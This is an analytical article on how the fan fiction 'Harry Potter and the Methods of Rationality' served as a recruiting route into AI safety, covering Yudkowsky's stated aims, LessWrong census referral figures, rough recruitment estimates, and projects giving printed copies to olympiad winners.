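# Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality as a recruiting tool for AI safety

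## What is the story, and what did its author want it to do?

*Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMOR) is a Harry Potter fan fiction novel by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI researcher. Yudkowsky published it free online, chapter by chapter, from 28 February 2010 to 14 March 2015. It has 122 chapters and, by the New Statesman's count (2025), 661,619 words.

In J. K. Rowling's original, Harry is an orphan whose aunt and uncle treat him badly. In Yudkowsky's version, the aunt has married an Oxford professor, and the couple bring Harry up on science. At eleven he learns that magic exists, goes to Hogwarts, the school for wizards, and starts running experiments on magic. When a teacher turns herself into a cat, he protests that she has violated the conservation of energy. The plot covers a single school year and ends with Harry defeating the dark wizard Voldemort.

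The story seems to have had a large and unusually committed audience, though the evidence of its size is rough. Volunteers translated all or part of it into fifteen languages, recorded it as a podcast with a cast of voice actors, and planned parties around the world for the final chapter. Vice's page on HPMOR describes a "sprawling, cult-like international fanbase".

Throughout the writing of the story, Yudkowsky worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit he founded in 2000 that was called the Singularity Institute until 2013. MIRI works on AI safety, which is research and policy work meant to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm, including human extinction. In 2009 he also founded LessWrong, a discussion site on reasoning and AI. The people who gathered around it and related blogs are known as the rationalist community. The Center for Applied Rationality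 (CFAR), a nonprofit that grew out of MIRI and became separate in 2012, runs workshops on reasoning. Effective altruism (EA), a related movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good, supplies much of AI safety's money and staff.

### What Yudkowsky said he wanted

While the serial was running, Yudkowsky mostly presented it as a way to teach people to think. The story site's *More Info* page, which he wrote during those years and which has since been edited, does not mention AI. He explained there that his pen name, "Less Wrong", came from the website, and told readers who wanted to know everything Harry knows, "and then some", to read the Sequences, his long series of LessWrong posts on reasoning. He also set out a "Rule of Rationalist Fiction", which says that the hero should win by thinking in ways that readers could in principle copy, never through inborn genius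 or a convenient gadget. He added that anyone who had learned something from the story could return the favour by blogging about it or telling friends.

Yudkowsky already connected teaching with the growth of his institute. In 2011 he told an interviewer that the Singularity Institute had been growing faster, and attracting more interesting people, since he sat down to explain the basics. He was talking about his blog posts, but the reasoning applies easily enough to the story too.

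The institute was more open about wanting recruits, though it was describing its outreach as a whole. In July 2012, MIRI (2012) announced that Yudkowsky was returning to technical questions after "a long hiatus from AI research to help with movement-building". MIRI's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) described twelve years of such work, including LessWrong and an annual conference, as necessary to build a community of support and "a pool of potential researchers". The institute then turned to research. In October 2013, more than a year before HPMOR ended, Yudkowsky told outside critics that his tactics were to hold research workshops and hand community growth to CFAR as far as possible (Open Philanthropy, *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, 2014).

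Yudkowsky (2015) made his plainest statement about recruitment in *Author's Note 119*, four days before the story ended. He wrote that some of his plans are too roundabout to summarise, and gave two examples in a parenthesis. One was that two years of blogging about rationality had been the best way to get a nonprofit into a position to make mathematical progress on AI. The other was why a Harry Potter fan fiction "would be a good way to recruit International Mathematical Olympiadists for that project". The International Mathematical Olympiad is the world championship for school-age mathematicians, a far narrower target than readers in general.

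It is less clear how early he had that target in mind. In the same note he said that HPMOR began as "a wacky fanfiction I was doing in my downtime", and regretted that he had come to take it more seriously. He told Vice that month that the plot had come to him spontaneously while he was reading a lot of Harry Potter fan fiction. If he had to rationalise the choice afterwards, he added, he would point to the richness of the setting for a curious mind and to how many people already knew it. Most likely, HPMOR began as a hobby with a teaching purpose, and its value for recruitment became obvious once mathematicians were reading it. His statements would also fit a plan that he had from the start and kept quiet about, and nothing he said in 2010 settles which is true.

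Ten years later, in a long interview with Gretta Duleba, *HPMOR: The (Probably) Untold Lore* (2025), Yudkowsky talked about character flaws, plot twists and the genetics of magic, but did not mention a recruiting aim. AI safety came up only when Duleba asked fans to pre-order his new non-fiction book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Others have described his purpose much more bluntly. The economist James D. Miller, an acquaintance of Yudkowsky's and a donor to the institute, argued in a 2012 book that HPMOR was an excellent marketing strategy for a warning that would otherwise sound like pseudoscience, because readers who first became more rational would be more willing to hear about an AI apocalypse. Miller thought this assumption was arrogant but correct. In November 2023, when a man whose name appears in the story briefly became head of OpenAI, 404 Media's *New OpenAI CEO Was a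 Character in a Harry Potter Fanfic* said that Yudkowsky had written the book "explicitly as a recruiting tool".

That goes further than his own words. He did say that recruiting was a purpose of the story, but only in a parenthetical remark five years in, and most of what he told readers was about reasoning and the craft of fiction. AI risk is less prominent in his statements about HPMOR than in later retellings of them.

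### How much AI is in the story

The story contains very little about AI, and Yudkowsky said this was deliberate. At a party to mark the last chapter, a guest asked whether the villain's contempt for reckless non-magical scientists reflected the author's own view of AI researchers. According to the transcript, *HPMOR Q and A by Eliezer at wrap party in Berkeley* (2015), he joked that this was unfair, since there were at least a dozen safety-conscious AI researchers on Earth. He then said he had tried to keep "that thing I spend all day talking about" out of a place where it did not belong, on the principle that a person who will not change his mind should at least be able to change the subject.

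He admitted a few exceptions. One was a line about there being only one king on a chessboard, and another was about Harry's need to improve or fail. A third was a small remark about a magic mirror, which fans called the mirror of VEC. VEC is CEV backwards, and CEV stands for "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's early proposal for what a superintelligent AI should aim at. A reader would have to know his technical writing to catch the reference.

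The last chapters deal with the end of the world. Voldemort, alarmed by prophecies, forces Harry to swear a magically binding vow never to risk destroying it. Yudkowsky suggested that nuclear weapons were the obvious reason for a character like Voldemort to despise ordinary humanity. He conceded that this resembled his own work, but said that anyone who thinks carefully about global catastrophe, in fiction or in life, ends up with similar attitudes. That explanation is a little doubtful, since he chose both the ending and the work. Still, a reader could finish all 122 chapters without meeting an argument that AI is dangerous.

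A guest also asked Yudkowsky that evening whether he had considered putting a hard problem to a crowd of clever people through fiction. He described a possible next book in which people command djinn that carry out mathematically precise orders with unlimited computing power, and the world keeps ending as a result. If a reader could work out a safe order, the characters would win and the reader would, he hoped, get a large cash prize. The djinn problem, which has no counterpart in HPMOR, is a thinly disguised version of AI alignment (the problem of getting a powerful AI to pursue what people actually value).

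### From the story to AI safety

Since the book leaves the argument about AI out, a reader had to pick it up somewhere else, and the route had several stages.

The early chapters show reasoning at work. In a crisis, Harry runs through rules of thumb, such as looking first at whatever seems most improbable and asking "what do I notice I am confused by". Near the end, Yudkowsky set readers an exam, asking them to get Harry out of an apparently hopeless trap. Hundreds responded, and he said at the party that some of their solutions were far better than anything he had thought of. Many people valued the lessons for their own sake. Moore (2015), in *Learn dozens of rationality concepts...with the help of Harry Potter*, recommended the story to anyone who finds cognitive biases and statistics dry.

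The second stage was LessWrong. The pen name referred to the site, and the information page directed readers to the Sequences. LessWrong's *Methods of Rationality fanfiction* page offered supplementary material for visitors from FanFiction.Net and links to discussion threads on the latest chapters. This stage introduced AI, since the Sequences run, in a description the New Statesman quotes, from Bayes' theorem (a rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence) to a godlike artificial intelligence.

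Sonia Joseph's case follows this pattern closely. According to Bloomberg Businessweek's *Silicon Valley's Obsession With the AI Apocalypse*, she found HPMOR at 14, felt that it spoke to "smart outsiders", and read it four times in her teens. She then looked for the author's other writing and found his warnings about AI. Not everyone who read those warnings was persuaded. One commenter on the transcript of the Berkeley party looked up "intelligence explosion", the idea that a machine able to design better machines would soon far exceed human ability, and called the argument "bogus".

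Readers could go on from the story to a CFAR workshop, where they met in person people who already cared about AI risk. The main menu of the HPMOR site lists CFAR next to the chapters and the fan art, and Yudkowsky used the story to ask for donations to CFAR.

Finally, Yudkowsky used the story to advertise jobs. According to Fanlore's *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, the story's preface on FanFiction.Net pointed to "Open job positions at a related nonprofit". The March 2015 note, titled "Shameless Blegging" (begging by blog), was more direct. Yudkowsky first asked for a Hugo Award nomination for Best Novel and an introduction to J. K. Rowling. He then told readers that MIRI needed at least one new executive who could start and run complicated projects without supervision, and that it was "very much looking for competent mathematicians" to work on AI alignment. He mentioned that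 Elon Musk had just committed $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, for research grants in the area.

The vacancies were real, and Yudkowsky advertised them in bold type to readers who had followed the story for years and were waiting for its last chapters. But the advertisement took up one paragraph of a long note, which was mostly about his future as a novelist.

### The 2012 plan to reach young mathematicians

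The fullest account of HPMOR as a recruiting tool came from Yudkowsky's colleague Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Singularity Institute at the time. In *Reaching young math/compsci talent*, Muehlhauser (2012) claimed that making AI safe would require new mathematics, so the institute wanted gifted young people in mathematics and computing. He gave three reasons for seeking young people: they are more open to radical ideas, not yet entrenched in careers and status games, and better at inventing mathematics. He said HPMOR was one of the institute's best tools for reaching them because a surprisingly large share of people in mathematics and computer science departments read it, but he gave no figures.

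The projects he listed as already under way included a plan to print the novel's first few chapters cheaply in Taiwan, ship them to the United States and distribute them to leading departments. They also included SPARC, a free summer programme on rationality for mathematically exceptional high-school students, at a cost of roughly $30,000. SPARC would hold no classes on existential risk, but he expected it to draw students towards altruism in general, the same indirect approach as the novel's. With more money, the institute could sponsor events such as the International Mathematical Olympiad and build a network in which every promising student always had a "next person" to talk to.

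The post itself drew a potential recruit, a 20-year-old in the second year of a mathematics degree. The student wrote in the comments that they already accepted the case about AI, and asked how to find out whether research was a realistic prospect. Muehlhauser gave them a colleague's email address.

Other commenters were warier. JoshuaZ warned that the mailings could look like spam and would "likely send crank signals". The replies concerned a different item on Muehlhauser's list, a proposal to mail bright students copies of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, an academic essay collection. One person replied that a book is not spam, and that he would glance at the first pages of anything he was sent, even *Dianetics* or the Book of Mormon. He said a book from a vanity press would strike him as cranky, but this one came from Oxford University Press, and its contributors no doubt disagreed with one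 another.

That is a fair defence of the Oxford book. It is a much weaker defence of the opening chapters of a Harry Potter fan fiction, cheaply printed and sent by an institute that few mathematicians had heard of. HPMOR had no respectable publisher, and its only author worked for the institute. People did enjoy reading it, but nobody in the exchange asked whether that would be enough to offset the first impression. Organisers later tested a version of the idea by giving whole copies to prize-winning students.

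The focus on youth drew objections too. One commenter asked whether the institute would turn away the eminent physicist Edward Witten, then about 60, and Muehlhauser said it obviously would not. Another cited a 1988 review of age and achievement, which found that mathematicians' output peaks in their late twenties or early thirties but the average quality of their contributions does not change with age. A third asked why the work needed elite talent when ordinary graduate students might be enough. Muehlhauser replied that raw mathematical ability mattered mainly for a later stage, when a small team under Yudkowsky's guidance would try to build a safe AI.

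One commenter asked for a reason to think that SPARC would do better than the established mathematics camps, which had more money and experienced teachers. Muehlhauser answered that those camps did not teach the same things or put students in touch with the institute, and he asked how the commenter would measure effectiveness. The commenter was not sure what a good measure would be.

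## How many people did the story bring in?

The best evidence comes from the LessWrong census, an optional survey of the site's readers that volunteers have run in most years since 2011. Several editions included a question about how respondents had found LessWrong, with HPMOR as a possible answer. In each edition from 2012 to 2024 with figures below, between a fifth and three-tenths of respondents chose it. Only some of these readers went on to AI safety.

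### The census figures

In the 2012 survey of LessWrong readers, 262 respondents said HPMOR had brought them to the site. In 2013, 400 of 1,636 respondents (24.4%) said the same. That year 912 respondents (55.7%) said they had read all of the story, so at least 512 of them had reached LessWrong some other way.

The census peaked at 3,083 respondents in 2016 and then shrank. Screwtape, a pseudonymous organiser of rationalist meetups, revived it and got 186 responses for *2022 Survey Results* (2023), 558 the next year and 279 the year after. The table gives the main routes in four editions, with a dash where a route has no separate figure.

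| Route to LessWrong | 2012 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents in the whole census | 1,195 | 186 | 558 | 279 |
| HPMOR (number) | 262 | 51 | 149 | 57 |
| HPMOR (share) | 22.1% | 28.8% | 28.5% | 21.9% |
| Slate Star Codex / Astral Codex Ten | – | 9.0% | 16.3% | 17.3% |
| Another blog | 23.5% | 9.0% | 9.6% | 10.4% |
| A friend | 12.4% | 13.6% | 11.1% | 12.7% |
| There from the start | 22.4% | 10.2% | 7.8% | 7.7% |
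| Search engine | – | 16.4% | 7.5% | 8.5% |
| Effective altruism site | – | – | 4.0% | 5.0% |

Slate Star Codex and its successor, Astral Codex Ten, are the blogs of Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who also ran the early censuses. People "there from the start" had followed Yudkowsky from Overcoming Bias, the blog where he wrote before founding LessWrong.

The shares are not perfectly comparable across years. Those for 2012 and 2013 are percentages of nearly everyone who took the census, including people who skipped the question, while the later ones exclude them. This makes the early figures slightly low, by less than a percentage point in 2012. The change in the list of answers is a bigger problem. Screwtape has described HPMOR as more or less always the largest source of referrals, and it does top the list in 2022, 2023 and 2024. In 2012 it came third, just behind other blogs and the Overcoming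 Bias veterans. Slate Star Codex did not exist then, and later organisers listed it separately from other blogs. Combined, blogs account for 27.7% of arrivals in 2024, well ahead of HPMOR. In 2023 HPMOR still leads, by 28.5% to 25.9%.

The story is the largest single source in recent editions of the survey, partly because of how the organisers drew up the list of answers. However the answers are grouped, it brought in about as many people as all the blogs that linked to the site combined. No other novel comes close. When organisers have offered "other fiction" as an answer, about 1% of respondents have picked it.

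The 2024 census is the most recent with referral figures. Another opened on 7 December 2025 and was due to close about a month later, but LessWrong's *Surveys* page listed no results from it as of June 2026.

### Who came, and when

HPMOR seems to have reached people the blogs did not. A LessWrong commenter who reanalysed the 2011 data found that 33% of women had come through the story, compared with 17% of men. Women were also more likely to have come through a friend (18% versus 10%). Men were more likely to have come from Overcoming Bias (29% versus 18%) or another blog (24% versus 13%). About equal shares of men and women came through search engines.

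Alexander looked for the same pattern in 2012 and thought it minor. Women were 14% of the people HPMOR had referred and about 10% of the whole sample. But his figures imply that roughly three in ten women had come through the story, compared with about two in ten men. That gap is smaller than in 2011 but not trivial, though the absolute numbers are small, since 14% of the 262 people referred is about 37 women.

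The story also kept bringing people in long after it ended. In the 2023 census, Screwtape looked separately at the 302 people who had been in the community for five years or less, and so had arrived at least three years after the final chapter. Of these, 65 (21.5%) had come through HPMOR, more than through any other single route. The share was about 38% among people who had been there longer, so the story's pull had weakened.

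The 2024 figures for the newest arrivals come from fewer people. Of the 42 who had joined within the previous year, eight named HPMOR and nine named Alexander's blogs. Even if those 42 had been a random sample of newcomers, the true share for HPMOR could be anywhere from about a tenth to a third.

Screwtape, who also came to LessWrong through HPMOR, half-seriously suggested that the best way to get more traffic would be for Yudkowsky to write another popular fan fiction. But Screwtape suspected that most people a Harry Potter story could reach had already been reached, and that the next such success would have to come from something quite different, perhaps a musical or a video game.

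### Why the shares may mislead

The people who fill in the census are volunteers, and probably unusually keen ones. In the *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* announcement, Screwtape openly invited even people who consider themselves only "rationalist adjacent", but admitted failing to cut the form to 70 questions. About a quarter of respondents in 2012 had read all or nearly all of Yudkowsky's Sequences, compared with about 40% in 2022. Screwtape guessed that fewer people were finding the survey, and that those who did were especially devoted to the site. They may well be devoted to the novel too. When the *2022 Survey Results* respondents named their favourite book, 15 of 113 chose HPMOR, three times as many as chose the runner-up, *Hyperion*.

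The advertising could have tilted the sample further. In December 2023, the biggest one-day jump in responses followed announcements on two podcasts. One was *The Bayesian Conspiracy*, whose co-host Eneasz Brodski had voiced Harry in the HPMOR audio version. Only 16 respondents said they found the link through that podcast. Even if all 16 had come to LessWrong through HPMOR, removing them would lower HPMOR's share by only about two points. But another 91 respondents came from Discord servers, and some of those servers may have been for the podcasts' listeners.

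Other biases work in the opposite direction. In 2012 Alexander was sceptical of his own totals because he knew people who had built their lives around the community and had not heard of the census until he told them. The census might also miss the kind of recruit that matters here, someone who read HPMOR, discovered the argument about AI, went into research and then had little time for LessWrong surveys.

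Long-standing members also make up a large share of respondents. Half of the 2023 respondents had been around for at least five years, and a quarter for at least ten. Someone who arrived during the serial's heyday and stayed has had many more chances to be counted than someone who left after a month. Adding up the yearly referral numbers to get a total would also count many people more than once, since more than half of the 2024 respondents said they had taken an earlier census.

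The surveys also rely on people's memories, which can be wrong. In 2023, four people said both that they had joined within the last five years and that they had been there since the Overcoming Bias days, which ended in 2009. Screwtape remembered finding LessWrong through a reminder in the author's notes to visit the site, but later checked and found such a reminder in only one or two of them. The memory may still be accurate. But a long novel someone loved is easier to recall than a link on a blog, which probably inflates the number of people who credit HPMOR in surveys taken years later.

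### The friend behind the book

Respondents had to choose one main answer, but the way people arrive is seldom that simple. In late 2012 a LessWrong reader pointed out that "I came from HPMOR" doesn't explain how someone found HPMOR, and ran a separate poll to ask.

The replies give details that a single tick leaves out. One person had gone from the web comic *xkcd* to TV Tropes, a website that catalogues storytelling devices, then to HPMOR and then to LessWrong. Another had found the novel on a message board, but read so much fan fiction that they would likely have come across it anyway. A third already knew Overcoming Bias when a link on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, led them to the story, so the novel was not their introduction. They read two chapters before wondering why the style felt so familiar.

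A fourth reader had followed a link in a chat room and had since persuaded at least three other people to read the book. One of them, the reader's partner, had been to a LessWrong meetup but did not read the site much. Another might soon start the Sequences. If those people took the census, they could truthfully tick either "HPMOR" or "a friend", and the totals would depend on which they chose. Some members lent the book out deliberately. A commenter on the 2013 results called it a very good tool for getting others to join, and told anyone who finished it and wanted more to try LessWrong.

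In these cases the friend and the book both contributed. Without the novel, the friend might have sent a link to a blog post about Bayes' theorem that the recipient ignored, or a determined friend might have succeeded with something else. The census does not distinguish the friend's influence from the book's. Giving copies to known recipients, as organisers later did with Russian olympiad winners, at least shows who got the book and from whom.

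Longer personal accounts can show the order of events, which a tick-box answer cannot. Sonia Joseph, the AI researcher who found HPMOR at 14, clearly read the story before she encountered its author's warnings about AI. Screwtape's path was shorter, and led to organising meetups rather than to AI research. Neither account can establish what would have happened without the book. A teenager keen enough to read such a long novel four times might have found the same ideas at 17 through a blog or a university society. Interviews are also a skewed sample, because reporters look for people whose lives took an unusual turn after reading HPMOR, and rarely for those who enjoyed it and went into unrelated careers.

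### From LessWrong to AI safety

Even a perfect count of the people HPMOR brought in would be a count of LessWrong readers, most of whom do not work on AI safety. In 2012, while HPMOR was still being published, Alexander asked readers which disaster was most likely to kill more than 90% of humanity before 2100. Only 13.5% of respondents chose hostile AI, fewer than chose an engineered pandemic (23%) or environmental collapse (14.5%). At least three-quarters of those who answered a question about donations had given nothing to Yudkowsky's institute or to CFAR over the year.

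In 2013, 105 respondents (6.4%) had attended a full CFAR workshop. By 2023, 82 people (15.6% of those who answered) worked or studied in AI, a category that includes both safety researchers and engineers improving chatbots. The site had by then filled up with posts about AI alignment. Asked whether this had been good for the world, readers gave an average rating of 6.7 on a scale from 1 to 10. One feature they requested was a button to hide AI posts.

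Two surveys from 2020 sampled people closer to AI safety. In one, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy surveyed people who were doing, or considering, work on the long-term future, which includes much of AI safety. Respondents answered in their own words, and Open Philanthropy tagged the answers by hand. Respondents could therefore mention HPMOR without being prompted, which is stronger evidence of its influence than choosing it from a list. But someone who wrote "LessWrong" or "Yudkowsky's essays" might have started with the novel and not thought it worth mentioning, and the tags don't distinguish a passing influence from a decisive one.

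The 2020 EA Survey, which was open to the whole effective altruism movement, listed routes into the movement but did not include HPMOR. Someone who found LessWrong through the story and then EA through LessWrong would probably have ticked LessWrong. The novel's absence from the list is not evidence that it was unimportant, and any gap between the two surveys' results would partly reflect differences between the questionnaires. Neither survey counted AI safety staff.

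### A worked estimate

A recruit here is someone who, without the book, would have entered AI safety later or not at all. For a crude estimate of how many recruits the 400 referrals of 2013 might represent, multiply 400 by the share who would not have found LessWrong in good time by another route, then by the share of those who went on to work in AI safety. Nobody has measured either share, so the percentages below are illustrative.

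| Assumptions | Would have come anyway | Brought in by the book | Went on to AI safety | Recruits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 80% | 80 | 2% | about 2 |
| Middling | 50% | 200 | 5% | 10 |
| Generous | 25% | 300 | 15% | 45 |

The middle figure of 5% is slightly below the share of the 2013 sample that had attended a full CFAR workshop. The high figure of 15% is about the share of the 2023 sample working or studying in any part of AI, so it is almost certainly too high for safety work alone.

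The figures in the table vary widely, but all are far below 400. Still, ten people would have been a substantial addition to the field, which was tiny at the time.

The multiplication also works only if the people who would have come anyway were no more inclined towards AI safety than the rest, which is doubtful. Suppose that 20 of the 400 ended up in the field. If half of all the referrals would have come regardless, the simple method means attributing 10 of the 20 to the book. But a teenager who is fascinated by mathematics and intelligent machines is the sort of person who would have found LessWrong eventually. If 15 of the 20 were like that, the book's contribution falls to five, plus any benefit from the other 15 starting earlier. The simple method could also give too low a number, if the story was especially good at reaching able people who never read blogs about economics or AI. The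 figures for women make that possibility hard to dismiss.

Finally, 400 undercounts the people the story had brought to LessWrong by 2013, because many readers never took the census. If one in three took it, and the rest resembled them, the story would have brought in 1,200 people and the middle estimate would rise to 30. Including people who arrived after 2013 would raise it further, as would including any who went from the novel to a workshop or a job without becoming LessWrong readers. On these figures, a few dozen recruits is a reasonable guess, but a total in the single digits or the low hundreds would not be very surprising.

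## What happened when copies were given to talented students?

Two separate projects planned to give printed copies of HPMOR to olympiad winners, one in 2019 and the other from late 2022. Each had a Russian organiser called Mikhail, and people still confuse the two projects.

### The 2019 grant

Early in 2019 Mikhail Yagudin, who was working with the group EA Russia, applied to the Long-Term Future Fund for $28,000. The fund pools donations from effective altruists and spends them on reducing risks to humanity's future, including risks from AI. He wanted the money to give HPMOR to contestants at that year's European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad (EGMO) in Kyiv and the 2020 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in Saint Petersburg.

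The plan went far beyond the Singularity Institute's 2012 idea of printing the opening chapters. About 650 students, roughly 200 at EGMO and 450 at the IMO, would each get the whole novel in four hardback volumes totalling about 2,000 pages. The olympiads' organisers would give the sets as prizes to every participant. Yagudin also hoped to include a CFAR leaflet on rationality and effective altruism.

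Oliver Habryka, the fund manager who argued for the grant, divided the case for it into three questions: how the book affects its readers, whether olympiad contestants are the right people to give it to, and whether the team could carry out the plan.

On the first, he wrote that a substantial number of the community's "top people" had come in through HPMOR and credited it with much of their approach to the long-term future. Some were receiving grants in the same round, and some were on the committee awarding them. He also thought the book teaches in three ways. Readers watch a character form a hypothesis, make a prediction and drop the hypothesis when the prediction fails. The characters have to use real findings from psychology and genetics, because these constrain the plot. And readers can work out much of the ending in advance, which gives them practice in treating the world as something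 they can understand.

Habryka knew these people and was probably right about what had influenced them. But he was counting successes among his own colleagues, and he estimated that hundreds of thousands of people had read the book. Even a hundred such successes would be fewer than one reader in a thousand. The grant made sense only if olympiad contestants were much more responsive than ordinary readers.

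He thought they were, because olympiads select strongly for intelligence and contestants are young enough not to have chosen a university. He had also taken part in events run by SPARC, a summer programme on rationality, and found the students altruistic and ambitious. But those students had already chosen to spend part of a summer on rationality, so they may not be typical of olympiad contestants. Asked why he favoured mathematics over engineering, he said that SPARC and its European counterpart, ESPR, already existed for any mathematicians the book inspired. Yagudin cited Agarwal and Gaule's 2018 paper *Invisible Geniuses*, which found that IMO gold medallists were fifty times more likely to win a Fields Medal than PhD graduates of the top ten American mathematics programmes. Most of the 650 students, however, would not be gold medallists.

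Habryka called the team the weakest link. He did not know Yagudin and had no strong endorsement of him, but was reassured that Yagudin was coordinating with SPARC and with the people behind a successful Russian printing of HPMOR. In the discussion of *No one has the ball on 1500 Russian olympiad winners who've received HPMOR*, Mikhail Samin (2025), who had led the Russian printing, denied that Yagudin had coordinated with the people behind it and said he had been surprised to learn of the grant.

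### The argument over evidence

A commenter named Morgan objected to the recommendation at length on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, writing that the grant "feels right but lacks evidence and careful analysis". Morgan argued that the novel was a poor way to draw olympiad students into effective altruism because it hardly mentions the movement. *Doing Good Better* and other introductions were more relevant and cheaper, Morgan wrote, and a link to a TED talk by the philosopher Peter Singer would cost nothing. Morgan also argued that if the fund wanted to teach reasoning, olympiad students were the teenagers who needed it least.

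Ben Pace, another commenter, thought the grant was one of the safest bets in the round. On reasoning, he said many of his fellow students at Oxford could calculate very well but could not apply the mathematics or explain what they had done. Habryka said he had seen the same gap among olympiad winners at SPARC. Winning contests and judging important questions well are quite plausibly different skills, but neither man had evidence that reading a novel improves such judgment.

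Yagudin had a better answer on the choice of book. The olympiad organisers he had contacted had read HPMOR, and he thought this was a large part of why they would give out anything at all. He did not think they would have accepted the other titles as prizes. This mostly rules out *Doing Good Better* as an alternative, but there may have been other ways to reach the same students with $28,000. Igor Terzic thought there were much cheaper ways, with material more directly about AI. He also thought Habryka had underestimated the risk to the movement's reputation.

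Habryka denied that the grant was meant to recruit. He said it would be "actively bad" to try to persuade high-school students to join the community, and that he wanted them to think better and to consider the long-term future. He also said that anyone trying to change the course of a minor's life should respect the student's autonomy, and he trusted the olympiads' own safeguards to protect that autonomy.

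This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the case for the grant. His first piece of evidence was that the book had brought people into the community. The application described the gift as a way for effective altruists or rationalists "to establish initial contact with about 650 gifted students". Yagudin also told Morgan that he had not approached the olympiad organisers as an effective altruist because he was "mindful of the reputational risks". A person can sincerely want teenagers to think for themselves and also expect some of them to end up in AI safety. But people running a contest for minors might reasonably want to know about that expectation before agreeing to hand out the prizes.

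Several commenters also worried that 2,000 pages would put students off, and one said that two kilograms of unrequested hardbacks would be a nuisance. Habryka replied that he had lent his printed set to at least five people, and guessed that perhaps one of them would have read the novel from a link or a few chapters. Booklets of the opening chapters had generally worked less well for him. Someone suggested trying both formats. Yagudin said there was no time to experiment before EGMO but that he would consider it for the IMO.

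### Where the money went

The Long-Term Future Fund's managers endorsed the project, but the fund did not pay for it. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) had to approve the fund's recommendations and never ruled on this one. According to the fund's *April 2019* (2019) payout page, a private donor decided to pay for the books before CEA had decided. The fund first announced a total of $923,150 for the round, including the $28,000 for the books. The final total of $875,150 leaves out that grant and one other.

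There seems to be no public account of whether any student received a set. In 2025 Samin said that the 2020 IMO had been cancelled and that the grant recipients should have returned most of the money. The olympiad did take place, but remotely for the first time because of the pandemic, as Quanta Magazine's *At the Math Olympiad, Computers Prepare to Go for the Gold* (2020) reported on the olympiad's opening day, 21 September.

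Because the olympiad was held remotely, the contestants never gathered in Saint Petersburg, and the organisers could not hand each of them a set of the books. Samin later found that posting his own edition from Russia to other countries cost $40 to $100 a copy. At those prices, postage to 450 students would have cost between $18,000 and $45,000. The larger part of the plan may well never have been carried out.

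In an outside review, *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere (2021) looked at 23 of the fund's grants from this period and judged 11 at least as successful as expected. To spare the grantees, he published only two of his individual verdicts. Neither concerned HPMOR, so the review doesn't show whether giving out copies worked either.

### What a copy would have to achieve

At $28,000 for 650 sets, each set comes to about $43. Yagudin called this an upper bound and expected to pay $34 to $40 per set for EGMO and less for the larger IMO order.

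Suppose, for illustration, that one extra AI safety researcher is worth $1 million to a donor. At $43 a copy, the gift breaks even if it produces one extra researcher for about every 23,000 copies. The 650 copies together would need a 2.8% chance of producing one.

Some students who read the book and later entered the field would have done so anyway. If *V* is the value of a researcher, *c* the cost of a copy and *a* the share of these students who would have entered anyway, the project breaks even if one such student enters the field for every *V*(1 − *a*)/*c* copies given out. The table gives rounded results for copies costing $43 each.

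| Value of an extra researcher | None would have entered anyway | Half would have | Nine in ten would have |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 2,300 copies | 1,200 copies | 230 copies |
| $1 million | 23,000 copies | 12,000 copies | 2,300 copies |
| $10 million | 230,000 copies | 120,000 copies | 23,000 copies |

If a researcher is worth $10 million, the books look like a good buy on almost any assumption. If a researcher is worth $100,000 and nine in ten apparent recruits would have entered the field anyway, the 650 copies would have to produce about three apparent recruits to justify their cost. That is a high bar, because the novel is very long and many of the students might never open it.

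The bar is so low in most of the table that a donor should be suspicious of it, because the same arithmetic would justify posting gifted teenagers almost anything with a tiny chance of changing their careers. The arithmetic also leaves out the organisers' time and any damage to the field's reputation, and it does not address Morgan's complaint that other books might do more per dollar. A $15 paperback would need only a little over a third of HPMOR's effect to be the better purchase.

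Sempere had a similar difficulty with a $39,000 grant from the same round, for Robert Miles's videos on AI safety. He calculated that the videos cost about seven cents a view, so one set of HPMOR cost as much as about 600 views. But he thought the defining factor was probably whether watching the videos produced researchers, donors or some broader change in society, and he could not measure that.

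### The Russian printing

Meanwhile, Mikhail Samin, who now runs two small AI safety nonprofits, had started a crowdfunding campaign to print HPMOR in Russian. It raised 11 million roubles, a record for Russian crowdfunding, according to the project's announcement on prog.world, *We give the book "Harry Potter and the Methods of Rational Thinking"*. The money paid for 21,000 three-volume sets, about 11,000 of which went to backers. The organisers had promised to give others to school and university students who won olympiads, and began sending them in December 2022.

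Samin said that no effective altruist money had paid for the printing, and that every student who received a set had asked for one. Sending sets only on request avoids giving students a two-kilogram parcel they don't want. It also means the recipients were already curious, and some had read the novel before they applied.

A few weeks after the first parcels went out, Samin described his hopes in *I have thousands of copies of HPMOR in Russian*. He hoped winners would read the book, share it with friends and pick up some of its values. They would then get emails about 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist careers guide, and go on to effective altruism and particular causes. He was also in a hurry, because Russia had just banned many mentions of LGBTQ people in books and he was not sure HPMOR would stay legal.

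About 250 of the first 400 or so recipients also asked for *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell's book on keeping AI under human control, and Samin bought copies for them. That is a high proportion, even allowing for how easy it is to accept a second free book. Russell's book also partly made up for the novel's lack of any argument about AI.

The next step was supposed to be emailing the students. In January 2025 Samin announced that he could contact 1,500 past and present students who had received HPMOR after winning Russian or international olympiads in mathematics, computing or the natural sciences. More than 60 of them had medals from the IMO or the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), its equivalent for computing. Almost nobody had followed up with them, because Samin had no time and the other Russian-speaking effective altruists were busy. "The only thing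 that ever happened", he wrote, was an email to some who were still at school about the Atlas Fellowship, a programme for talented teenagers. A couple of them became fellows.

It was odd to stop there, because printing and posting the books was the expensive part and emailing the recipients would have cost very little. Samin thought that a Russian-speaking researcher would probably do more good by going through the list of medallists, writing to the promising ones and offering each a call than by doing most technical alignment research.

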